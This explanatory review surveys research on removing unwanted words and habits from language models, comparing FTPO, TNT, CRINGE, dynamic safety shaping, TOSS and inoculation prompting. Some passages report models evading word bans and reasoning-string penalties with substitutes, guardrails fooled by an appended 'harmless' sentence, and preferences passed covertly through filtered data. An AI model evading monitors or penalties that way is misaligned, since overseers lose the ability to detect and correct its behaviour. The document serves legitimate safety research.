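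The goblins were mostly harmless, and OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be charming. Other changes in style can do more damage. Wu and colleagues report that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher finetuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes mattered, and they agreed with false beliefs more often. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those scores wouldn't have noticed the problem.

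### What replaces an overused phrase?

OpenAI found its first two creature words because a researcher happened to notice them. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, automated the search for overused phrases, which they call "slop". They had a model write 2,000 pieces of fiction and compared how often each word or short phrase appeared there and in human writing:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{frequency in the model's writing}}{\text{frequency in human writing}}$$

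The name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in the output of Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, as in human text. The list for this model starts with the phrases that have the highest ratios of frequency in model output to frequency in human text. One version of the list contains 1,000 words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases.

Such a list would have included "raccoon" and "pigeon" if the model used them much more often than people do, even if nobody had complained about them. But the ratio doesn't distinguish good uses from bad ones, and it varies with the kind of writing. It would also be poor at finding insults, because a chatbot may insult people less often than human writers do but still too often.

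Paech and colleagues tested two ways of removing the listed phrases. One is a sampler that checks the text as the model generates it. When a listed phrase appears, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. Because it acts only on whole phrases, it can block "catatonic" without blocking every word that starts with "cat", as a simple token ban may. It can also allow a listed phrase when nothing else fits, so a user can still get an essay about tapestries even if "tapestry" is on the list.

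At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase and, according to a GPT-5 judge, slightly improved the writing. But it slowed generation by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000, so the researchers used it to produce data for finetuning.

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) trains the model only at the position where a listed phrase would begin. In one example, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess". Training makes "Elara" less likely and makes several alternatives that the model also found plausible, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", more likely. It stops raising an alternative once that word leads "Elara" by a set margin, and it penalises changes to the logits of all other words.

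FTPO specifies replacements, which the unlikelihood loss doesn't, but those replacements may still be bad. If "idiot" were on the list and "moron" weren't, the sampler could offer "moron" as an alternative after "You absolute", and FTPO would then train the model to prefer it. Judging by its loss formula, though, FTPO would at first push "legend" up about as hard as "moron" if the sampler offered both, whereas the unlikelihood loss favours "moron" ten to one. Paech and colleagues tested only stylistic phrases and leave toxic text for future work.

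The table gives their results for Gemma. Diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, scaled so that the original model scores 100. The original model scored 67.8 for writing quality.

| Training | Phrases on the list | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
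| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the phrases and did much less damage than DPO on the same data. On Llama-3.3-70B, which was more easily damaged, the researchers limited training to the final layer, and FTPO removed only 66% of the phrases.

None of these columns shows which phrases replaced the old ones. The removal rate counts only listed phrases, so a new cliché wouldn't affect it. The fall in diversity under DPO suggests that the model used a narrower range of words, but repetition caused by overtraining could also explain it.

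Paech and colleagues also compiled lists of the most overused words and phrases for many models and several human authors, then grouped the lists by similarity. The list for an FTPO-trained Gemma was closer to the human authors' lists than any other model's was. This is indirect evidence that training didn't simply exchange the old clichés for others typical of language models. But the comparison only covers which phrases top each list and doesn't show how heavily the model uses them.

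Paech and colleagues anticipated that new clichés might appear. Their software can run extra rounds of the search while the first list is banned, to catch slop that, according to a comment in its settings, "emerges after the initial set is banned". But the settings for the 2,000-phrase list allow no new entries from later rounds. Running those rounds and publishing the phrases that became more common would directly measure substitution.

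Paech and colleagues cite a 2023 machine translation benchmark in which models got around word bans by using slightly different spellings or closely related forms. In 2025, researchers reported that models penalised for using specific strings in their written reasoning learned to use other strings instead.

### When the training data never mentions the habit

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a preference could pass from one model to another through text that never mentioned it. A filter for creature words could therefore miss some of the text that carries the habit.

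Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeated it:

1. A prompt tells one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A second copy, the student, receives ordinary finetuning on the remaining sequences, without the prompt about cats.
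5. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student may then name cats much more often, sometimes with a reply like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" A token-level annotator looking for mentions of cats would find nothing to flag in the training data.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they finetuned through OpenAI's service. They also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, but only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. They finetuned Qwen with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's "rank" determines how many independent directions of change it can make.

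Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the LoRA rank. They trained each student on 10,000 number sequences and asked it 50 questions, 100 times each. For a teacher with a preference for wolves, the share of student answers containing "wolf" was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The reported baseline without this training was 8.9%. The best rank differed between animals, and a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

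The results also depended on the system prompt. The 50.4% came from students trained and tested with the same system prompt, which said that the model was Qwen. Without a system prompt in the test, the figure was 12.9%. In another run, students trained with a prompt that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt and 0.9% with the Qwen prompt. This preference spread much less beyond its training prompt than the goblin habit did in OpenAI's models.

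Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable side effect of LoRA and the prompts. Their evidence supports this for the open models they tested, but doesn't settle whether it holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its finetuning service works.

The preference seems to spread through particular tokens. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for digits where the teacher's prediction differed from the student's. Masking the loss on those digits eliminated the effect. Token-level masking can therefore stop a preference from spreading, but no human reader would have connected the tokens that needed masking with cats.

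This leaves open whether answers from a goblin-prone model could pass on the habit even if OpenAI's filter removed every creature word. The results with full finetuning suggest this is less likely when training updates all the weights. Nobody has published a test with a habit that reinforcement learning produced.

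## What reduces the dependence on complete labels?

Developers rarely know every harmful word before training starts. They can label the model's output again after each round of training, or replace word labels with scores from a model that takes context into account. They can also constrain the model's behavior without listing harmful words, for example by making it refuse harmful requests. Each approach still requires some knowledge in advance, but some of it is much easier to get than a full list of harmful words.

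### Labelling again after training

In the earlier example, one round of TNT removes "idiot" and raises the probability of "moron" from 0.10 to 0.143. The developers can then have the finetuned model write new replies. If the annotator flags "moron" this time, a second round sets its probability to zero, and the acceptable words share all the probability.

Zhang and colleagues point out that developers don't have to specify every unwanted token at the start, because TNT's updates can come in any order. Removing "moron" first would raise "idiot" to 0.333 and the acceptable words to 0.667, and then removing "idiot" would give the same result as removing the two in the opposite order. Each step deletes some words and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, so the ratios between the surviving words never change. Training on examples of good text doesn't generally have this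 property, because a good example doesn't show how probable its words should be, whereas the correct probability of a flagged token is known to be zero.

This is a property of TNT's targets, and a trained model only comes close to its target. Suppose the first round leaves "idiot" with a probability of 0.02. If the developers treat the finetuned model as the new original and flag only "moron", the second target keeps that leftover probability and raises it slightly. It is safer to compute the second target from the untouched original model, using the combined flags from both rounds. This also keeps accidental changes from the first round out of the second target.

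Repeated rounds of labeling and finetuning can find missed words because the model substitutes them for the words it has learned to avoid. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs "moron" once "idiot" is gone, so the annotator sees it. Each round reveals the next insult in the ranking until a harmless word ranks first. Any insults ranked below that word stay hidden, so later rounds should sample at random instead.

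If an annotator missed a random third of the insults each round, a ninth would be left after two rounds and a twenty-seventh after three. But some misses aren't random. Suppose one of the sixty "acceptable" words is "git", which the annotator doesn't know is an insult. The two rounds raise its probability from 0.010 to 0.017, and more rounds with the same annotator won't lower it. A new annotator would probably help more than a third pass by the same one.

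Every round requires new outputs, new labels and more training. Zhang and colleagues still prefer this to controlling the output during generation, because rules and extra models slow the system down, and each new rule slows it further. More rounds of finetuning don't make the model slower to run.

### Judging the words the model almost wrote

Annotators could flag "moron" in the first round if they also saw the model's likely alternatives. The ten most probable words after "You absolute" include both insults, and TNT can act on both flags at once.

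The annotator now has to make ten judgements at that position instead of one. A 50-token reply would take 500 judgements, so developers would probably do this only at positions where someone has already flagged a word. They would then miss positions where the model happened to write "legend" but could have written "idiot". Generating several replies to each prompt would catch some of these.

Skipping the human judgements would take less work but be less precise. The unlearning method by Li, Wang and colleagues automatically penalises the model's most probable alternatives. That makes sense when most of those alternatives restate a fact the model should forget, but after "You absolute" it would penalise "legend" as well as "moron".

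### When the alternative is another insult

An older method compares each unwanted token with an alternative that the model itself supplies. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, trained dialogue models on good and bad responses. They used ordinary likelihood training on the good ones. For each token in a bad response, their method looks at the model's most probable other tokens, draws one according to its probability, and trains the model to prefer it. If $s^-$ is the logit of the unwanted token and $s^+$ is the logit of the alternative, the loss is

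$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

The loss is small when the alternative's logit is well above the unwanted token's. Unlike the unlikelihood loss, it raises the logit of a specific token. It also doesn't require anyone to supply a correction.

The method excludes only the unwanted token as an alternative, so the alternative can be another insult. If it draws from the five most probable alternatives to "idiot", it picks "moron" 71% of the time. The average gradient step then raises the logit of "moron" about eight times as much as that of each acceptable word among the five. That is slightly better than the factor of ten under unlikelihood, but the method still trains the model towards a near-synonym.

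Adolphs and colleagues' full procedure gives later rounds a chance to correct this:

1. Train the model on the good and bad responses.
2. Have it write new responses to the training prompts.
3. Use a classifier, trained on the original examples, to label the new responses as good or bad.
4. Add them to the data and train again.

If the classifier labels "You absolute moron" as bad, the next round trains against "moron" too. If it doesn't, the response joins the *good* examples, and ordinary training reinforces the insult. A near-synonym that the classifier misses can become more common with each round, whereas TNT would only keep it at its original probability or raise that probability through renormalisation.

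Adolphs and colleagues report that one round of training generally beat most of the methods they compared it with, and that repeated training gave the best overall model on all three of their tasks. One task was to keep a 400-million-parameter chatbot from giving toxic replies. A safety classifier judged those replies, so insults it didn't detect could have become more common.

### Scoring a response as it unfolds

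A guardrail model uses the whole context to judge whether a conversation is safe, unlike a word list. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses such a model to weight the training loss, a method it calls dynamic safety shaping.

The setting differs from TNT's. A company lets customers finetune a chatbot on their own data, some of which may be harmful, and wants the chatbot to remain as safe as it was. The method reveals each training response to the guardrail five tokens at a time. After each chunk, it computes a score $V$ from 0 to 1 for how likely the response so far is to be safe. The loss for each token in the chunk is

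$$V \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + (1 - V)\,\lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss for imitating the training text, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance from the original model, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 in most of the experiments. The model learns to imitate safe chunks and to stay close to its original behaviour on unsafe ones. If the guardrail gives "You absolute moron" a score of 0.2, the imitation loss gets a weight of 0.2 and the $D_{\text{KL}}$ term gets 0.4. Nobody has to put "moron" on a list, but training still slightly encourages the word.

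In the main test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chatbot, was finetuned on a dataset containing only harmful examples. GPT-4o then judged how many of the model's responses to two sets of harmful requests, HEx-PHI and AdvBench, were safe. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Training | Safe on HEx-PHI | Safe on AdvBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.5% | 90.2% | 47.5% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 4.9% | 3.3% | 47.2% |
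| Extra protection for the first five tokens | 35.8% | 51.5% | 46.5% |
| Removing examples the guardrail flags | 56.4% | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| Dynamic safety shaping | 72.1% | 89.4% | 47.3% |

Dynamic shaping kept the model almost as safe as before. In a more realistic test, where harmful examples replaced only 5% of a set of maths problems, 95.0% of the model's AdvBench responses were safe with dynamic shaping, against 55.2% with filtering. The model also solved slightly more of the maths problems with dynamic shaping.

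The experiments also include guardrails that make more mistakes. In one test, the researchers ended every harmful response with a sentence claiming that the response was harmless, which fooled the guardrail much more often.

| Guardrail | Harmful examples missed | Safe on AdvBench, filtering | Safe on AdvBench, dynamic shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 3% | 79.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama Guard 8B | 18% | 56.4% | 90.2% |
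| Granite Guardian 2B, misled by the added sentence | 34% | 14.8% | 84.6% |

If the guardrail misses a harmful example, filtering lets all of it into training. With dynamic shaping, the guardrail can still give low scores to parts of a response that it accepts as a whole, because it scores the harmful part before it reaches the misleading sentence at the end.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* concludes that a guardrail's miss rate affects the result, but its figures don't show this clearly. The guardrail that missed 18% gave the best AdvBench result of the four tested, and the 3.84-point drop the paper mentions is between two guardrails that both missed 3%.

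None of these tests used a guardrail that *always* misses one kind of harm, which is the closest parallel to labels without "moron". The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover that case either. It says that

$$\text{harm after} \le \text{harm before} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the model has moved from the original and $\delta$ is the guardrail's miss rate on the harmful chunk it finds hardest. If the guardrail passes even one kind of insult every time, $\delta$ is 1. The formula then says only that the share of harmful responses is at most 100% or more, which is always true.

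Another limit, reflected in the "harm before" term, is that the loss holds the model to its original behaviour on unsafe text and doesn't push harmful words below their original probability. If the original chatbot says "moron", this method gives developers no direct way to stop it. Even so, some models became safer than they were at the start. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 73.7% to 86.2% on AdvBench, although its training data was entirely harmful.

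Scoring 100 harmful examples in five-token chunks took less than half a minute with the smaller Granite guardrail on a machine with eight GPUs. Scoring after every token took almost two minutes, but in a separate test with the misleading sentence, it raised safety on AdvBench from 82.9% to 86.9%.

### Finding harmful tokens by comparing two models

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* deals with the same customer-data problem without a guardrail. Its method, TOSS, scores each token in the customer's data with the two finetuned copies described earlier, one trained on harmful examples and one on useful ones:

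$$S = \log \frac{p_{\text{harmful}}}{p_{\text{useful}}}$$

where the two probabilities are those that the copies give the token after the same prefix. Suppose the harmful copy gives "moron" 20% and the useful copy gives it 1%. The score is 3.0. If they give "legend" 1% and 2%, its score is −0.7. TOSS masks the loss on the highest-scoring 10% of tokens in the whole dataset and trains normally on the rest.

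The researchers finetuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a mix of 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to those of a model that had ordinary finetuning on all the data. SEAL is an earlier method that discards whole examples.

| Method | Safety, Anthropic test | Safety, HEx-PHI | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 50% | 50% | 50% |
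| SEAL | 58.2% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| TOSS | 88.8% | 87.5% | 68.4% |
| TOSS-Pro | 88.9% | 93.8% | 68.9% |

TOSS-Pro improves the harmful copy in rounds. In each round, it finds the customer examples that contain the highest-scoring tokens, adds them to the harmful training set, trains the harmful copy further and scores everything again. Choosing the added examples at random didn't help, so the improvement came from finding relevant harmful text, not just from extra training.

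TOSS depends heavily on how many harmful examples it starts with. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it won about 70% of the HEx-PHI comparisons when the harmful copy was trained on 1,300 examples, but only 44% with 500, which is worse than ordinary finetuning. After two rounds of TOSS-Pro, the figure was about 74% from either starting point. TOSS-Pro's rescoring can therefore make up for a small harmful sample, but these results don't show that it can make up for one that lacks a particular kind of harm.

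In another experiment, the researchers left privacy violations out of the harmful copy's training and then added harmful privacy examples to the customer data. TOSS still won 88% and 91% of comparisons on two safety tests, but it was compared against a very unsafe model. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell only from 94.7% to 77.2% on one test and from 87.6% to 53.0% on the other. These success rates may be too high, because they come from keyword matching, which can miss a refusal in unusual words.

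The method may have worked on the new category because it detects how a response begins as well as what it is about. In the paper's analysis, finetuning changed the model most in the first few tokens, where offers to help replaced refusals such as "I cannot assist you". Those offers are similar whether the request concerns privacy or violence. But an unfamiliar insult in the middle of an ordinary reply lacks this signal.

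TOSS requires training two extra models and running both over all the data, but developers can reuse the selected tokens for any model that splits text the same way. Tokens selected with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model also improved safety in smaller models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, though by less.

### Using a monitor as the annotator

Both methods above protect a chatbot from bad customer data. A context-reading model can also label a chatbot's unwanted responses so that training makes the harmful parts less likely. *From Judgment to Interference* tried this by labeling DPO data with its Streaming Content Monitor, a model trained on the FineHarm labels to stop harmful responses while a chatbot is still writing them.

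Ordinary DPO pushes down a rejected response as a whole. In the token-level version, the monitor gives each token $t$ of the rejected response a harm score $s_t$, and the response enters the loss as

$$\sum_t s_t \log \frac{p(y_t)}{p_{\text{original}}(y_t)}$$

Tokens with a score near zero contribute little to the loss, so training concentrates on the parts the monitor scores as harmful. The preferred response enters the loss as usual.

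The researchers tested this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety restrictions, and GPT-4.1 rated the results from 1 to 10. They report better harmlessness scores than with ordinary DPO, but slightly lower helpfulness (5.42 against 5.61). On prompts about insults, the harmlessness score fell from 7.50 before training to 6.50 after ordinary DPO, so penalising whole rejected responses didn't reduce every kind of harm in this test.

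FineHarm's rule starts from harmful sentences, so "moron" gets a label whenever the language model behind the dataset classified its sentence as harmful, even if nobody thought of the word. This is an advantage over a word list, though the rule also flags many harmless words. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and it didn't vary the monitor's accuracy. They also warn that the monitor may miss kinds of harm that its training data didn't cover.

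Guardrails, TOSS's harmful copy and the monitor all pass on their blind spots to the model they help train.

### Protecting refusals instead of listing insults

Developers can also leave harmful words unlabelled and instead protect the words that the model uses to behave well. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for such words by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, with its base model. They recorded the chatbot's responses to harmful requests. At each position in these responses, they measured how much more probability the chatbot gave each token than the base model did, then averaged the differences.

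The top ten "safety tokens" were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Most are pieces of refusals, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide".

To test whether these tokens matter, the researchers raised the logits of the top 50 in the base model. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas raising the logits of 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many ordinary questions the altered model would also refuse.

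Blocking the 50 tokens raised the attack success rate only to 41.5%. Wang, Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can't easily refuse in other words. But most attacks still failed, so the model may have found other ways to refuse, which would mean that refusal words, like harmful ones, have near-synonyms.

Their finetuning method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the model's probabilities for the safety tokens move away from those of the original chatbot. All other tokens can change freely. When the training example is itself harmful, the original chatbot also gives refusal words less probability, because it has to predict each next word after the beginning of a harmful answer. The researchers therefore also run the original chatbot without the user's request and mix the two sets of predictions, relying more on the second when the harmful context seems to have weakened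 the refusal.

They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful, for each of three ordinary tasks. The table shows how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, succeeded afterwards. The rate before finetuning was 7.0%.

| Task | Harmful requests that succeed, ordinary finetuning | With the constraint | Task accuracy, ordinary finetuning | With the constraint |
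|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Film review sentiment | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| News topics | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

The constraint prevented most of the damage and reduced accuracy only slightly, but the maths model was still about four times as likely as the original to comply. The true rates may be higher because the judge, Llama Guard 8B, missed 18% of the harmful examples in the dynamic-shaping experiments.

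The choice of tokens accounts for less of this result than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, penalizing departures from the original model across the entire vocabulary gave a success rate of 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered it to 69.0%, and giving the more important ones greater weight lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the predictions made without the user's request then lowered it to 10.5%. The last change, reducing those predictions' influence later in the response, raised it slightly to 13.5%.

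The most encouraging result for incomplete labels is that a list of 50 tokens was enough, and safety stayed fairly stable as the list grew to 1,600. A short list covers most refusals because chatbots refuse in a few standard phrases. A list of insults is harder to complete because people keep inventing new ones.

But a refusal is the right response only to some prompts. Someone who asks for an opinion on a poem should get an answer that doesn't include the word "moron". The constraint doesn't directly prevent that word, because it isn't a safety token and ordinary training reinforces it wherever it appears in the data. The constraint also requires an original chatbot that already refuses well.

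### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting, introduced in 2025, changes the prompts in the training data but not the responses. Suppose developers want a chatbot to learn a casual style from forum replies, but many of the replies contain insults. They add an instruction such as "Insult the person you are replying to" to the prompts during training and remove it when people use the chatbot.

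The idea is that a model which already follows instructions can predict the insults from the added instruction. Training then has less need to change how the model behaves without that instruction, so the model is less likely to learn to insult by default. Because the instruction describes a behaviour instead of listing words, it covers "moron", "git" and the village insult as well as "idiot". It should work best when it makes the original model produce the behaviour, since otherwise training still has a lot to change.

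Zhao and colleagues found that the goblin habit spread less from a distinctive prompt than from a plain one, which fits this explanation. But their prompts didn't ask for goblins, so this isn't a direct test of inoculation. The habit also spread beyond OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, even though that prompt was distinctive.

Inoculation can't help with a behaviour that nobody has noticed. In November 2025, OpenAI could have written an instruction to mention goblins and gremlins, but that might not have covered "raccoon" and "pigeon". An instruction to compare things to small creatures would have covered all four, but only someone who had already noticed the wider habit could have written it. By then, removing the reward that caused the habit would have been more direct.

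This approach also has a drawback if the behaviour is dangerous, because the model still learns to produce it on request. That may be acceptable for goblins or mild insults, but it would be a bad way to handle instructions for building weapons.

### What developers must know beforehand

To stop a chatbot from using insults it already knows, training must lower their probability with a method such as TNT, CRINGE or token-level DPO. Dynamic shaping, TOSS, the safety-token constraint and inoculation mainly stop new training data from making a model worse. The table compares what each method requires before training and what it can still miss.

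| Remedy | Required beforehand | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rounds of TNT | Annotators who will recognise an insult when the model writes it | Insults they don't know, or that never appear in the samples |
| Judging likely alternatives | Annotators who will recognise an insult in a list of candidates | Insults outside the list, or at positions nobody checks |
| CRINGE with repeated training | Good and bad responses, and a classifier or person to label new ones | Insults labelled as good, which training then reinforces |
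| Dynamic safety shaping | A guardrail and an original model that is already safe | Harm the guardrail passes, and harm the original model already produces |
| TOSS and TOSS-Pro | A sample of harmful text and a sample of useful text | Harm unlike anything in the harmful sample |
| Token-level DPO with a monitor | A monitor trained on similar harm, and pairs of preferred and rejected responses | Harm the monitor doesn't recognise |
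| Constraint on safety tokens | A chatbot that refuses well, its base model and a set of harmful requests | Insults in answers to ordinary requests |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour | Behaviour the description doesn't cover |
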